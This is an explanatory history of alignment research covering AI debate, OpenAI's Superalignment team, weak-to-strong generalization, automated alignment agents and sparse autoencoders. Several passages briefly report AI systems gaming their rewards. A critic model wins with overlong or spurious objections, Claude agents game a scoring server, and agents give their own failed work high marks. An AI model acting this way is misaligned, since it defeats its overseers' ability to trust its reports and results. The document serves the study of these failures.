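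In early experiments in 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues tried debates of one or two turns about long stories, which did not make judges significantly more accurate. The next NYU study, by Julian Michael and colleagues in 2023, used stronger debaters. Michael says in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that they hired half of NYU's debate team to argue over questions about a story the judge could not see. For comparison, the researchers introduced consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong. Judges were significantly more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. But debate did not help when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

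In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues tested language models as debaters, again with a story hidden from the judges. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and judges did even better when the researchers selected for persuasive debaters. That is encouraging because training debaters to win also trains them to persuade. But a debater can help simply by quoting the hidden text, and Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage shrinks when judges can read the text themselves.

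At Google DeepMind, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested this in 2024 with problems in mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge could see all the information and was at a disadvantage only in being less capable. Debate tended to beat consultancy, but it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. The comparison with consultancy also somewhat favors debate, because researchers usually assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, and a judge who hears only a case for the wrong answer will do badly.

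Elasky and colleagues removed this handicap by letting one model give its own answer, while a critic decided whether to agree. They tested five pairs of models on coding and logic problems, always with a weaker model as judge. In three pairs, adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts by 7 to 16 points on a score that weights right and wrong answers equally. Most of the gain came from judges rejecting wrong answers they would otherwise have accepted. Debate made no difference in the other two pairs, where the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge tended to summarize the critic's objections instead of checking them. Further rounds of argument had no measurable benefit, so a single critique may be enough when no one is training the debaters. The researchers acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

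### Training with debate

None of this shows what happens when a developer trains a model on a judge's decisions, which is what debate was for. In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested this kind of training at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another model supplies the reward, and reward hacking means learning to exploit that model's mistakes.

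A Gemini model played both roles, solving a mathematics problem as Alice and criticizing the solution as Bob. A weaker, fixed Gemini model then voted eight times on whether Alice was right. If six votes went to Alice, she earned 0.75 and Bob earned 0.25. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With Bob, her accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The gain of about two percentage points is small. Staying near the peak matters more, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

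This worked only after the researchers limited Bob's critiques to 150 words. In earlier runs without a limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased toward long text. The limit also prevents him from explaining a complicated flaw properly. In another 2026 experiment, by Wells and colleagues, accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues suspect the difference is partly because the other group started from a model that had nearly mastered its problems.

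### What later theory did about obfuscated arguments

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and a colleague proposed doubly efficient debate in 2023. The 2018 theorem had assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. In the new protocol, an honest debater needs only polynomial computation, and a dishonest one gains nothing from having exponentially more. The guarantee covers a limited class of problems. In 2025 the same researchers extended the guarantee with prover–estimator debate. Alice splits a claim into subclaims, and Bob gives each a probability of being true. Alice then picks one and says whether his probability is too high or too low. Alice gains much less from hiding a flaw in a subclaim because Bob only has to give reasonable probabilities, without finding the flaw.

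The method requires a stable argument, one whose conclusion does not flip when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) made this condition easier to work with. In its protocol, Alice breaks a claim into subclaims, and Bob either disputes one of them or shows that her breakdown is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses.

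Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have about a one in four chance of finding one she is wrong about. If Alice says instead that 50 papers support the claim, a single mistake could overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. He can instead win by objecting to the breakdown.

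Now suppose each paper's correctness depends on 99 further claims, and each of those on 99 more. The tree has 99³, or 970,299, claims at the bottom. Bob's chance of following a false claim all the way down is about (1/4)³, or 1 in 64, so around 300 repeated debates would catch Alice with 99% probability. In general, if Bob has a 1 in ρ chance at each level and there are d levels, the number of debates needed grows like ρ^d, where ρ measures how sensitive the breakdown is. Honesty is also each player's best strategy whatever the other does, which prover–estimator debate does not guarantee.

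Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box, with no known structure. All earlier theory on debate has treated it that way. So the theory solves the 2020 problem for robust arguments, much the kind that Barnes and Christiano already thought safe, and specifies how robust they must be. It does not help with long chains of reasoning in which one bad step ruins the conclusion. Nobody knows how many important questions depend on such chains. Long mathematical proofs do, although a computer can check formal ones without debate.

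In 2025 Marie Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Irving's later employer, sketched a debate-based safety case, which is a structured argument that a developer could use to show that a system is safe. According to Elasky and colleagues, it depends on debate supplying a trustworthy reward, and on further assumptions about obfuscated arguments and about whether training converges and explores enough. The institute also raised money for outside research. In posts about its Alignment Project, Irving announced more than £15 million for many kinds of alignment and control research, not just debate. The project drew over 800 applications from 42 countries. About 100 were very promising, which left the project £13 million to £17 million short. By 2026 Irving had moved to Resolution, a new organization working on the alignment of superintelligence, and 80,000 Hours interviewed him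 as its cofounder and chief scientist.

### What remains unsolved

A protocol can have an honest winning strategy that training never finds. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (November 2026) argues that research on scalable oversight should therefore center on learning. Most of that research has focused on what a judge could certify in principle. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that a debater can tell the truth about the disputed claim and still frame the evidence so that the judge draws the wrong lesson from it or evaluates later questions differently.

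The judges may be the hardest part. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with a total of 507 people. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar topic, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Roughly half started with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, where guessing would have given 50%, while consultancy did not help. Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

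Pooling several people's votes and giving confident voters more weight worked best, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. That is still far below the 90% OpenAI's team was aiming for in 2019, though the questions were different from OpenAI's physics problems.

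## 2023 to 2024: OpenAI builds and dissolves the Superalignment team

Debate and amplification are ways to help a human supervisor. In 2023 OpenAI also began to study how much a powerful model can learn from a supervisor who stays weak. Its Superalignment team, founded in July 2023 and dissolved ten months later, did this work.

### The plan and the 20% promise

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. They wanted to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, AI much smarter than people, within four years. OpenAI planned for AI to do much of the work. The company would first build an automated alignment researcher, a system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, and then use vast amounts of computing power to have it help align more capable systems.

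The team would still have to align the first automated researcher. During training, other AI systems would help people judge its work, and the team would study how models supervised on easy tasks behave on tasks people can't supervise. The team would then search the model's behavior and internal activations for problems. It also planned to train misaligned models on purpose to test whether its methods detected them. According to a footnote in the announcement, success would include convincing the machine learning and safety community that the problem was solved.

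Most of OpenAI's earlier alignment team joined the Superalignment team, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). Training AI to do alignment research had already been one of the earlier team's aims, so the launch mainly added a deadline and a promise of computing power.

OpenAI's promise of "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" applied only to what the company had secured by July 2023. If that was 100 units and the company secured 900 more by 2027, the team would be due 20 units out of 1,000, or 2%. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, left out this limit when it told its newsletter readers that the team was "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute." The schedule was unclear even to the team. One source in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) said the promise might have meant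 equal shares each year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

### How weak-to-strong generalization works

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), the team's first paper, studied how people would supervise a superhuman model. No one could test this in 2023, so the paper used a stand-in that anyone could set up, in which a small model supervises a large one.

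The researchers first trained a small model on correct labels for some task, such as deciding whether a movie review is positive. The small model then labeled new examples, making some mistakes, and the researchers trained a large model on those labels. They also trained a copy of the large model on correct labels, to see how well it could do with perfect supervision. Their measure was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

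PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the small model gets 60% of reviews right, and the large model gets 75% right when trained on the small model's labels and 90% when trained on correct labels. The PGR is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60), or 0.5. It would be 0 if the large model trained on the small model's labels did no better than the small model, and 1 if it did as well as it does with correct labels.

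A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would also get 60%. Burns and colleagues argued that a student can do better because a large pre-trained model can already tell a sarcastic review from a sincere one. The labels mostly serve to identify the task, and they can do that even with some mistakes. Consistent with this, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller students did.

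### Where it worked and where it failed

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computing power to pre-train as the smallest. "GPT-2-level" below means a small member of this family, not GPT-2 itself.

| Task | Gap recovered by plain training on weak labels | Gap recovered with the best simple fix |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, GPT-2-level model supervising GPT-4 | typically about half | nearly 80% |
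| Chess puzzles | near 0 with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 40% when the two models were close in size | higher, especially for large students |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer | about 10% | 10 to 20 points more |

The fix for the language tasks was a confidence term, which rewards the student for sticking to its own answer. In simplified form, the student's loss becomes

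loss = (1 − α) × (loss against the weak label) + α × (loss against its own answer)

Suppose the student classifies a review as negative and the weak label is "positive." Let p be the probability the student assigns to "negative." The loss is then −(1 − α) × ln(1 − p) − α × ln(p), which is lowest when p equals α. With α at 0.75, training pulls the student toward 75% confidence in its own answer, instead of toward 0% as it would without the extra term. The term also preserves the student's confident mistakes, and small students did slightly worse with it than without it.

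For chess, the researchers passed labels through models of intermediate size to the largest one. For preferences, they first trained the student on the text of ChatGPT conversations without showing it which answers people liked.

The worst result came on predicting preferences, which is what the reward model does in RLHF and so the task closest to how developers align chatbots. Even when the two models were close in size, plain training almost never recovered more than 20% of the gap. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF will probably work poorly for superhuman models without further research. They called their fixes proofs of concept and did not recommend using them in products.

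Students also overfit to the weak labels. When the supervisor was much smaller, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have recovered about 5 more points of the gap on preferences and 15 more on the language tasks. But finding that peak requires correct labels, which nobody supervising a superhuman model would have.

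Burns and colleagues gave two reasons why even the good results may be too optimistic. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, so they may copy human mistakes more easily than GPT-4 copied a small model's. And GPT-4's training text probably contained human answers to questions much like the test questions, while a superhuman model may have learned things that no one has written down. To partly address the second problem, the researchers used AlexNet, an old image classifier, to supervise a newer model that had learned from images without labels, and the newer model still did much better than AlexNet. They did not test whether their reward models would stay reliable when another model was trained against them, which is when reward models tend to fail.

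### Money for newcomers

Outsiders could join this line of research cheaply because OpenAI released code, and the experiments worked with any pair of models and needed no human raters. On December 14, 2023, OpenAI also launched a $10 million grant program with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google (For Our Posterity, *Superalignment Fast Grants*). The program absorbed more than $2 million that OpenAI had planned to give out as prizes, according to a note in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* on a talk by Burns (2023).

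OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants offered academic labs, nonprofits and individuals between $100,000 and $2 million. Graduate students could get $150,000 for a year, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. The list of research topics began with weak-to-strong generalization, followed by interpretability and scalable oversight. Applicants needed no experience in alignment, and OpenAI wrote that it was "actively looking" for people who wanted to work on the subject for the first time. Recipients had to send a short email every quarter, and OpenAI expected them to make their results public.

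At least one grant reached people from a neighboring field. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) thanked the program for part of their funding in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Lang and Sontag had earlier co-written a paper on extracting information from clinical text with language models. The team also had National Science Foundation funding, so the grant may have affected what they studied more than whether they could do research.

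Applications closed on February 18, 2024, and OpenAI promised answers within four weeks. About two months after those answers were due, OpenAI dissolved the team that had designed the program.

### How the team ended

Sutskever announced on May 14, 2024 that he was leaving, and made no complaint about safety. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2024), he endorsed the company's leaders and said he was confident they would build artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI as capable as people in all areas) "that is both safe and beneficial."

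Leike explained his own resignation three days later, saying he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities, "until we reached a breaking point," as Goldman and Kahn quote him. In Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), he says much more of the company's effort should go into preparing for the next generations of models, and that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute." OpenAI told the team's roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the group and reassigning them within the company.

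Kahn's six sources said the team got its computing power from a budget that OpenAI revised every quarter. Between revisions, researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity, but managers routinely turned the team down. The sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and that others, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, helped make the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions.

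Five of the sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when the board fired Sam Altman with Sutskever's vote and then reinstated him. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the shortage had existed from the beginning. The sources spoke anonymously and may have had grievances, but Leike had said much the same under his own name.

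Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, published a reply to Leike, which appears in full in Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns*. They thanked him, counted scalable oversight among the hard problems still to solve, and said OpenAI would "keep doing safety research targeting different timescales," but did not mention the 20%. They also wanted "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing, which Kahn took to mean more testing of models in development and less theory about future ones.

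More people left over the summer. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at the company, that the number of people working on AGI safety there had fallen from about 30 to about 16. "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up," he said. Kokotajlo had left in April, was a critic of the company, and could not speak for everyone's reasons. But Goldman also names people who left, including Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu. Counting Sutskever and Leike, at least five of the twelve researchers who wrote the weak-to-strong paper had left.

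### What OpenAI gave up, and where people went

OpenAI published no negative result to explain the decision. The December paper reported failures, but its researchers called the results "highly encouraging" overall, and nobody at the company seems to have called the approach a dead end since. The public argument was about computing power and priorities. OpenAI's managers may have refused the team's requests because they privately doubted the research, or because they wanted the chips for products.

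The company gave up a dedicated group with a deadline and senior leaders who could ask for resources on its behalf, but some of the research continued. Kokotajlo told Goldman that some of those who stayed were working on similar projects in other teams. OpenAI published SAE research in June 2024, and soon afterward the CriticGPT paper, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), thanked Leike and Sutskever "for their vision of superalignment."

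Leike joined Anthropic before the end of May. *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* (Lazzaro, 2024) quotes his plan "to continue the superalignment mission" there, with a team for scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and automated alignment research. This was close to the plan he had helped announce at OpenAI ten months earlier.

John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder, was supposed to take over Leike's responsibilities, according to a Verge report relayed by Techyes. In August he left for Anthropic too, Fortune (2024) reported. However, he told colleagues that he was not leaving for lack of support and that OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to investing in alignment research. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, which had raised $1 billion by September 2024, according to Fortune (2024).

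OpenAI has since paid for outside research in other ways. It gave $7.5 million to the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which awarded £27 million to 60 projects in its first round, according to *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects* (Cummings, 2026). In April 2026 it also announced a fellowship of about five months for outside researchers (OpenAI, 2026). The fellowship's priorities include safety evaluation, robustness, privacy and the oversight of AI agents, and are broader than those of the 2023 program, which focused on superhuman systems.

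### Weak-to-strong research without the team

Research on weak-to-strong generalization continued after OpenAI dissolved the team. In May 2024 alone, outsiders published at least three theoretical papers on it: one by Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, one by Moses Charikar and colleagues, and *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization*. Work on these papers must have started before the team was dissolved, so they are evidence of the work that the December paper and the grants attracted, not of how people reacted to the closure.

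Charikar's group worked out a simple case in which the student must do better than its supervisor. Think of each model's answers as a point in space, and measure error by squared distance. The student can only reach points in a certain region, which has no dents and contains the correct answers. The supervisor's point lies outside the region. Training moves the student to the point in the region closest to the supervisor, and it follows that

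student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

The misfit is the squared distance between the student's answers and the supervisor's. In this simple case, the student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the misfit, so if the supervisor's error is 25 and the misfit is 16, the student's error is at most 9. A developer can measure this minimum improvement without knowing any correct answers. But a student flexible enough to copy every mistake has a misfit of zero, so the formula guarantees no improvement. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes later work that builds on the same idea.

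No published count of weak-to-strong papers seems to exist, but at least six appeared between March and July 2026. By then the team's terms had become standard. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), another survey, lists scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalization as the two general approaches to superalignment.

Some of the new theory supports Burns and colleagues' explanation. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) finds that without pre-training, noise keeps the student from learning anything useful from a weak supervisor. In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), the weak labels bring out a feature the student has already partly learned, but the supervisor's errors limit how accurately the student can learn it.

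The practical results are more modest. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) returns to human preferences, the task with the worst earlier results. A model with 0.5 billion parameters was trained on 30% of a set of human preferences, then labeled the rest to train models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. Averaged over four topics, the resulting models beat a baseline 56.6% of the time, while models trained on the human labels beat the same baseline 53.9% of the time. The weak model's labels did no worse than human ones, which is encouraging, but the gains are small and the judge was another model.

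Other researchers have applied the idea to AI agents. In *A Sober Look at Agentic Misalignment in Automated Workflows* (2026), agents that reviewed their own work mostly gave it 4s and 5s even when they had failed, while a weak-to-strong method caught more of the errors. However, *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) warns that a strong model can be confidently wrong exactly where its weaker supervisor has a blind spot.

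### Automated researchers at Anthropic

In April 2026 Anthropic tested the other half of the 2023 plan by having copies of Claude do weak-to-strong research. Two human researchers first spent seven days improving four promising methods from earlier work. They reached a PGR of 0.23 with a 0.5-billion-parameter model supervising a 4-billion-parameter one. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then took over. According to The Decoder, each had its own workspace, a vague starting direction, a forum shared with the others and a server that scored its attempts. After five more days the copies reached a PGR of 0.97, for about $18,000.

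The agents worked 800 hours in total, far more than two people can work in a week. gentic.news reports that Anthropic found no statistically significant improvement when it applied the winning method to a production Claude Sonnet model. The agents had probably found a method that suited those two small models and that dataset. They also gamed the scoring in ways the researchers had not expected. In a technical post, Anthropic concluded that the main bottleneck in alignment research is now designing tests that agents can work toward without overfitting. It released the test environment, data and baselines so outsiders can run similar experiments.

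A later study had somewhat more success with larger models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten known problems, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and outperformed ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. The comparison favors the agents, though, because each person had only one attempt and up to eight hours.

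In both studies the agents could score their attempts. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that they can't do this for much of alignment research, because it depends on vague judgments, such as what a test result implies about a model's safety. Agents may make systematic mistakes that nobody detects in these judgments. One remedy is to train agents on easier tasks and rely on the skill carrying over, but no one can directly check whether it has.

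## 2023 to 2024: dictionary learning results start a wave of sparse autoencoder research

The Superalignment team's plan included searching a model's internal activations for problems, which requires knowing what the activations mean. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain a neural network's behavior by studying its internal computations. From late 2023, much of this research centered on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which break activations down into entries from a learned dictionary.

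### One neuron, many meanings

Many neurons, the units of a network that each output one number, respond to unrelated things, which makes it hard to understand a network by studying one neuron at a time. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. An older image classifier has a neuron that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

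Superposition may be why a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A network in superposition stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own pattern across several neurons. These patterns overlap, so the concepts interfere with one another. Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated superposition in small artificial networks when each concept was rare in the training data.

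*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates the idea with three colors and two neurons. Suppose the network gives the colors these patterns, which point 120 degrees apart:

red = (1, 0), green = (−0.5, 0.87), blue = (−0.5, −0.87)

All three colors change the first neuron's value, so no single color describes it. If all three appear at once with equal strength, they cancel out to (0, 0), the same as when no color appears. The scheme works only because colors rarely appear together.

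Anthropic first tried to train models without superposition, but the models' neurons still had several meanings. Bricken and colleagues explain why using a model with one on/off neuron that must predict the next word in four equally common situations, each followed by a different word. If the neuron fires only in situation A, the model always gets A right but must guess among three words in the other situations, for an average loss of ¾ × ln(3), or 0.82. If the neuron fires in both A and B, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln(2), or 0.69. Training therefore favors the neuron with two meanings. The team turned to separating the meanings of neurons in ordinary models after training.

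### How an SAE works

An SAE takes a list of activations, x, and its encoder computes one number for each entry in the dictionary. These entries are latents, which many papers call features.

f = ReLU(W_enc × x + b_enc)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which switches those latents off. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original activations from the latents that are still on:

x̂ = W_dec × f + b_dec

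Training adjusts the weights W and the offsets b. Each column of W_dec is one latent's direction, with a length fixed at 1. The loss is

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes the use of latents, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Researchers don't specify in advance which concepts the SAE should learn.

Suppose an SAE has learned the three color directions, with offsets of zero, and the network receives green at strength 2. The activations are (−1, 1.73). Multiplying them by each direction gives −1 for red, 2 for green and −1 for blue, and ReLU turns these into 0, 2 and 0. One latent now clearly represents green, which was previously spread across two ambiguous neurons. The decoder multiplies the green direction by 2 and recovers (−1, 1.73). If red and green appear together at strength 1, though, the encoder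 outputs only 0.5 for each because their patterns interfere.

The penalty also causes the SAE to underestimate strengths, an effect researchers call shrinkage. With λ at 0.4, reporting green's true strength of 2 gives a loss of 0.8. Reporting 1.8 gives a lower loss of 0.76, with 0.04 from the error and 0.72 from the penalty.

### Two scores and what they miss

Researchers usually judge an SAE on sparsity and reconstruction. The sparsity score, L0, is the average number of latents active at once. To score reconstruction, they put the SAE's version of the activations back into the running model and measure how much worse it predicts the next word:

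loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_original)

L_zero is the model's loss when researchers set the activations to zero. Suppose the original loss is 2, zeroing the activations raises it to 12, and the SAE raises it to 2.2. The score is then 9.8 / 10, or 98%. Zeroing does so much damage that even a poor SAE scores well. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reported a score of 98.2% for an SAE trained on GPT-4. With that SAE in place, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power.

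Even excellent scores would not show that the latents are the model's real concepts. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited latents could assign one to every possible set of activations. It would reconstruct everything perfectly using only one latent at a time, but it would be like a phrasebook with a separate entry for every possible sentence.

Later tests found less extreme versions of this problem. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on artificial data built from 128 known features. One kind of SAE recovered 98.4% of them when it could use 20 latents at a time, but only 23.4% when it could use 50, although extra latents generally make reconstruction easier. In another study, SAEs trained on networks with random weights sometimes got interpretability scores similar to those of SAEs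 trained on real models. A random network has learned nothing, so those scores can't measure only learned concepts.

### The results that drew people in

Outside researchers had begun testing SAEs soon after *Toy Models of Superposition* came out, and they published a full paper on language models shortly before Anthropic did. That paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), came from researchers at EleutherAI, Apollo Research, the Bristol AI Safety Centre and MATS, which pairs trainees with AI safety mentors. They used two small open models from EleutherAI's Pythia family. To score a latent, they had GPT-4 describe it from sample texts and then use the description to predict when it would be active on other texts. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

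The latents scored far better than neurons or features from older statistical methods in the models' early layers, but hardly better in the last layer. The first five latents in the dictionary scored between −0.11 and 0.57. The highest-scoring one supposedly represented the number 5, but it also responded to some names.

In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues followed by studying a one-layer model with 512 neurons much more closely. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training text, but 81% of the text on which one latent was active and 98% of the text on which it was strongly active. Removing the latent made the model worse at predicting Arabic. The neuron that matched it best responded to a mixture of non-English languages. A second model, trained from a different random start, had a nearly identical latent, so the first was probably not an accident of training. The researchers acknowledged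 choosing examples that were easy to check.

Their model was tiny, and many people doubted the method would work on a commercial one. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, May 2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, using SAEs with up to 34 million latents. Hoagy Cunningham, who had led the outsiders' paper, was now on Anthropic's team. One latent responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, although the SAE had been trained only on text. When the researchers fixed this latent at ten times its normal maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Another latent responded to many kinds of programming errors. Turning it up made Claude report an error in correct code, and turning it strongly down made Claude ignore a real one.

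The team also found latents for deception, power-seeking and biological weapons, but warned that it had not shown any of them to be useful for safety. About 65% of the latents in the largest SAE were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words), which left about 12 million working ones. Templeton and colleagues thought Claude might have orders of magnitude more concepts than they had found. With existing methods, finding them all would take much more computing power than it took to train Claude.

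Gao and colleagues published their GPT-4 results in June 2024, weeks after OpenAI dissolved their Superalignment team. Their SAE kept only a fixed number of the strongest latents for each input, which made the penalty unnecessary and avoided shrinkage. Only 7% of its 16 million latents were inactive across inputs, so it had more working latents than Anthropic's largest SAE.

In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Google DeepMind's Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues addressed shrinkage differently. Their gated SAE first determines which latents are on, then estimates each one's strength separately, and the penalty applies only to the first step. It needed about half as many active latents for similar reconstruction. But when raters judged how meaningful 342 latents were, mostly without knowing which type of SAE each came from, the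 gated ones scored only 0.13 points higher on a scale from 0 to 2, a difference that could be due to chance.

### What the labs gave away

Anyone could repeat Cunningham's experiments, which used a small model, but not the later ones. In *Gemma Scope* (2024), Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wrote that the cost of training SAEs was limiting research outside industry, and that much of the work on large models was hard to build on because the models were proprietary. In response, they released a free collection of SAEs for Google's open Gemma 2 models.

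| Date | Source | Model studied | Largest SAE | What outsiders could use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Cunningham and colleagues | Pythia, up to 410 million parameters | thousands of latents | code |
| October 2023 | Bricken and colleagues | one-layer model | 131,072 latents | a browser for the latents, training advice |
| May 2024 | Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | 34 million latents | pages showing examples for selected latents |
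| June 2024 | Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | 16 million latents | code, SAEs for GPT-2, a viewer |
| 2024 | Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2, up to 27 billion parameters | about 1 million latents | more than 2,000 trained SAEs, a tutorial, a demo |

Training the Gemma Scope SAEs took over 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3, and at least 12 times what OpenAI had used for the RLHF run on its largest InstructGPT model. The saved activations filled about 20 pebibytes, or more than 20,000 one-terabyte drives. No ordinary university group could have paid for this. With Gemma Scope, a student could download an SAE for any layer of the two smaller models, or look up latents on Neuronpedia, a public website that shows the texts on which each latent is active.

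The labs also shared practical knowledge that would not normally reach a journal. The Google DeepMind interpretability team modeled its published notes on Anthropic's regular updates and reported failures in them. For example, the team found that a new Anthropic technique for reviving inactive latents worked worse than the older method until the team modified it.

Some lab staff mentored newcomers directly. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind supervised trainees at MATS, including Connor Kissane. Kissane's group worked out how to train SAEs on the outputs of attention layers, the parts of a model that move information between words. Lieberum and colleagues then used this approach in Gemma Scope, so the lab also benefited from the trainees' work.

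### How fast the research grew

No yearly count of SAE papers seems to exist, but several partial counts suggest rapid growth. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues described "a flurry of work" since the 2023 papers and cited 13 projects. Some addressed shrinkage, and others applied SAEs to image models or to a network that plays Othello. At least two of the 13 came from frontier labs. Outsiders had built open SAEs for GPT-2 before OpenAI released its own.

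Activity increased around the time the tools were released that summer. A forum index, *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)*, lists posts from June to October 2024 on subjects that include steering image models and looking inside the preference models used in RLHF. That fall, Alice Rigg skimmed about 4,000 titles submitted to ICLR 2025, a major machine learning conference, and listed more than 120 papers of interest. Rigg's search terms included "SAE" and "sparse," but also "oversight" and "scaling law," so the list covers interpretability and neighboring subjects, not just SAEs. By October 2026, Lamsiyah and colleagues had included 138 studies in a survey limited to language and closely related uses.

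The number of jobs in mechanistic interpretability was also growing. In April 2024, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) advertised positions in the area and described it as "a small field, although growing quite quickly."

### Doubts and replies

In early May 2024, Stephen Casper, who had led the 2023 critique of RLHF, gave probabilities for ten things Anthropic's next SAE paper might accomplish. After *Scaling Monosemanticity* came out, Casper (2024), in *EIS XIII*, counted three of them, slightly below the 3.74 his probabilities had added up to. The seven that the paper missed included matching rival methods at finding and removing a harmful behavior. His main objection was that Anthropic had not shown SAEs to be competitive with existing methods at practical tasks.

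Casper thought Anthropic was relying on hand-picked demonstrations, and worried that the research was better explained as "safety washing" than as practical safety work. One commenter asked whether steering Claude with latents counted as a practical use. Casper replied that a fair test would choose the changes to the model in advance, make them with SAEs and compare the results with those of other editing methods. Templeton and colleagues had compared some latents with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations, but had built those probes from very few examples.

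Other commenters defended the paper. One argued that learning whether the method works on large models was valuable in itself, and that independent researchers could run many of the missing tests but not the scaling experiment. This is a good reason for Anthropic to run that experiment first, though it doesn't answer Casper's question about usefulness.

They also disagreed about publicity. Casper partly blamed Anthropic's presentation for a policy memo that said recent advances had "resolved" the problem of AI being a black box. Commenters blamed the memo's author, the investment firm a16z, because Anthropic's researchers had said openly that much remained to be done. The paper states that its training objective is only a stand-in for interpretability and that nobody knows how good a stand-in it is.

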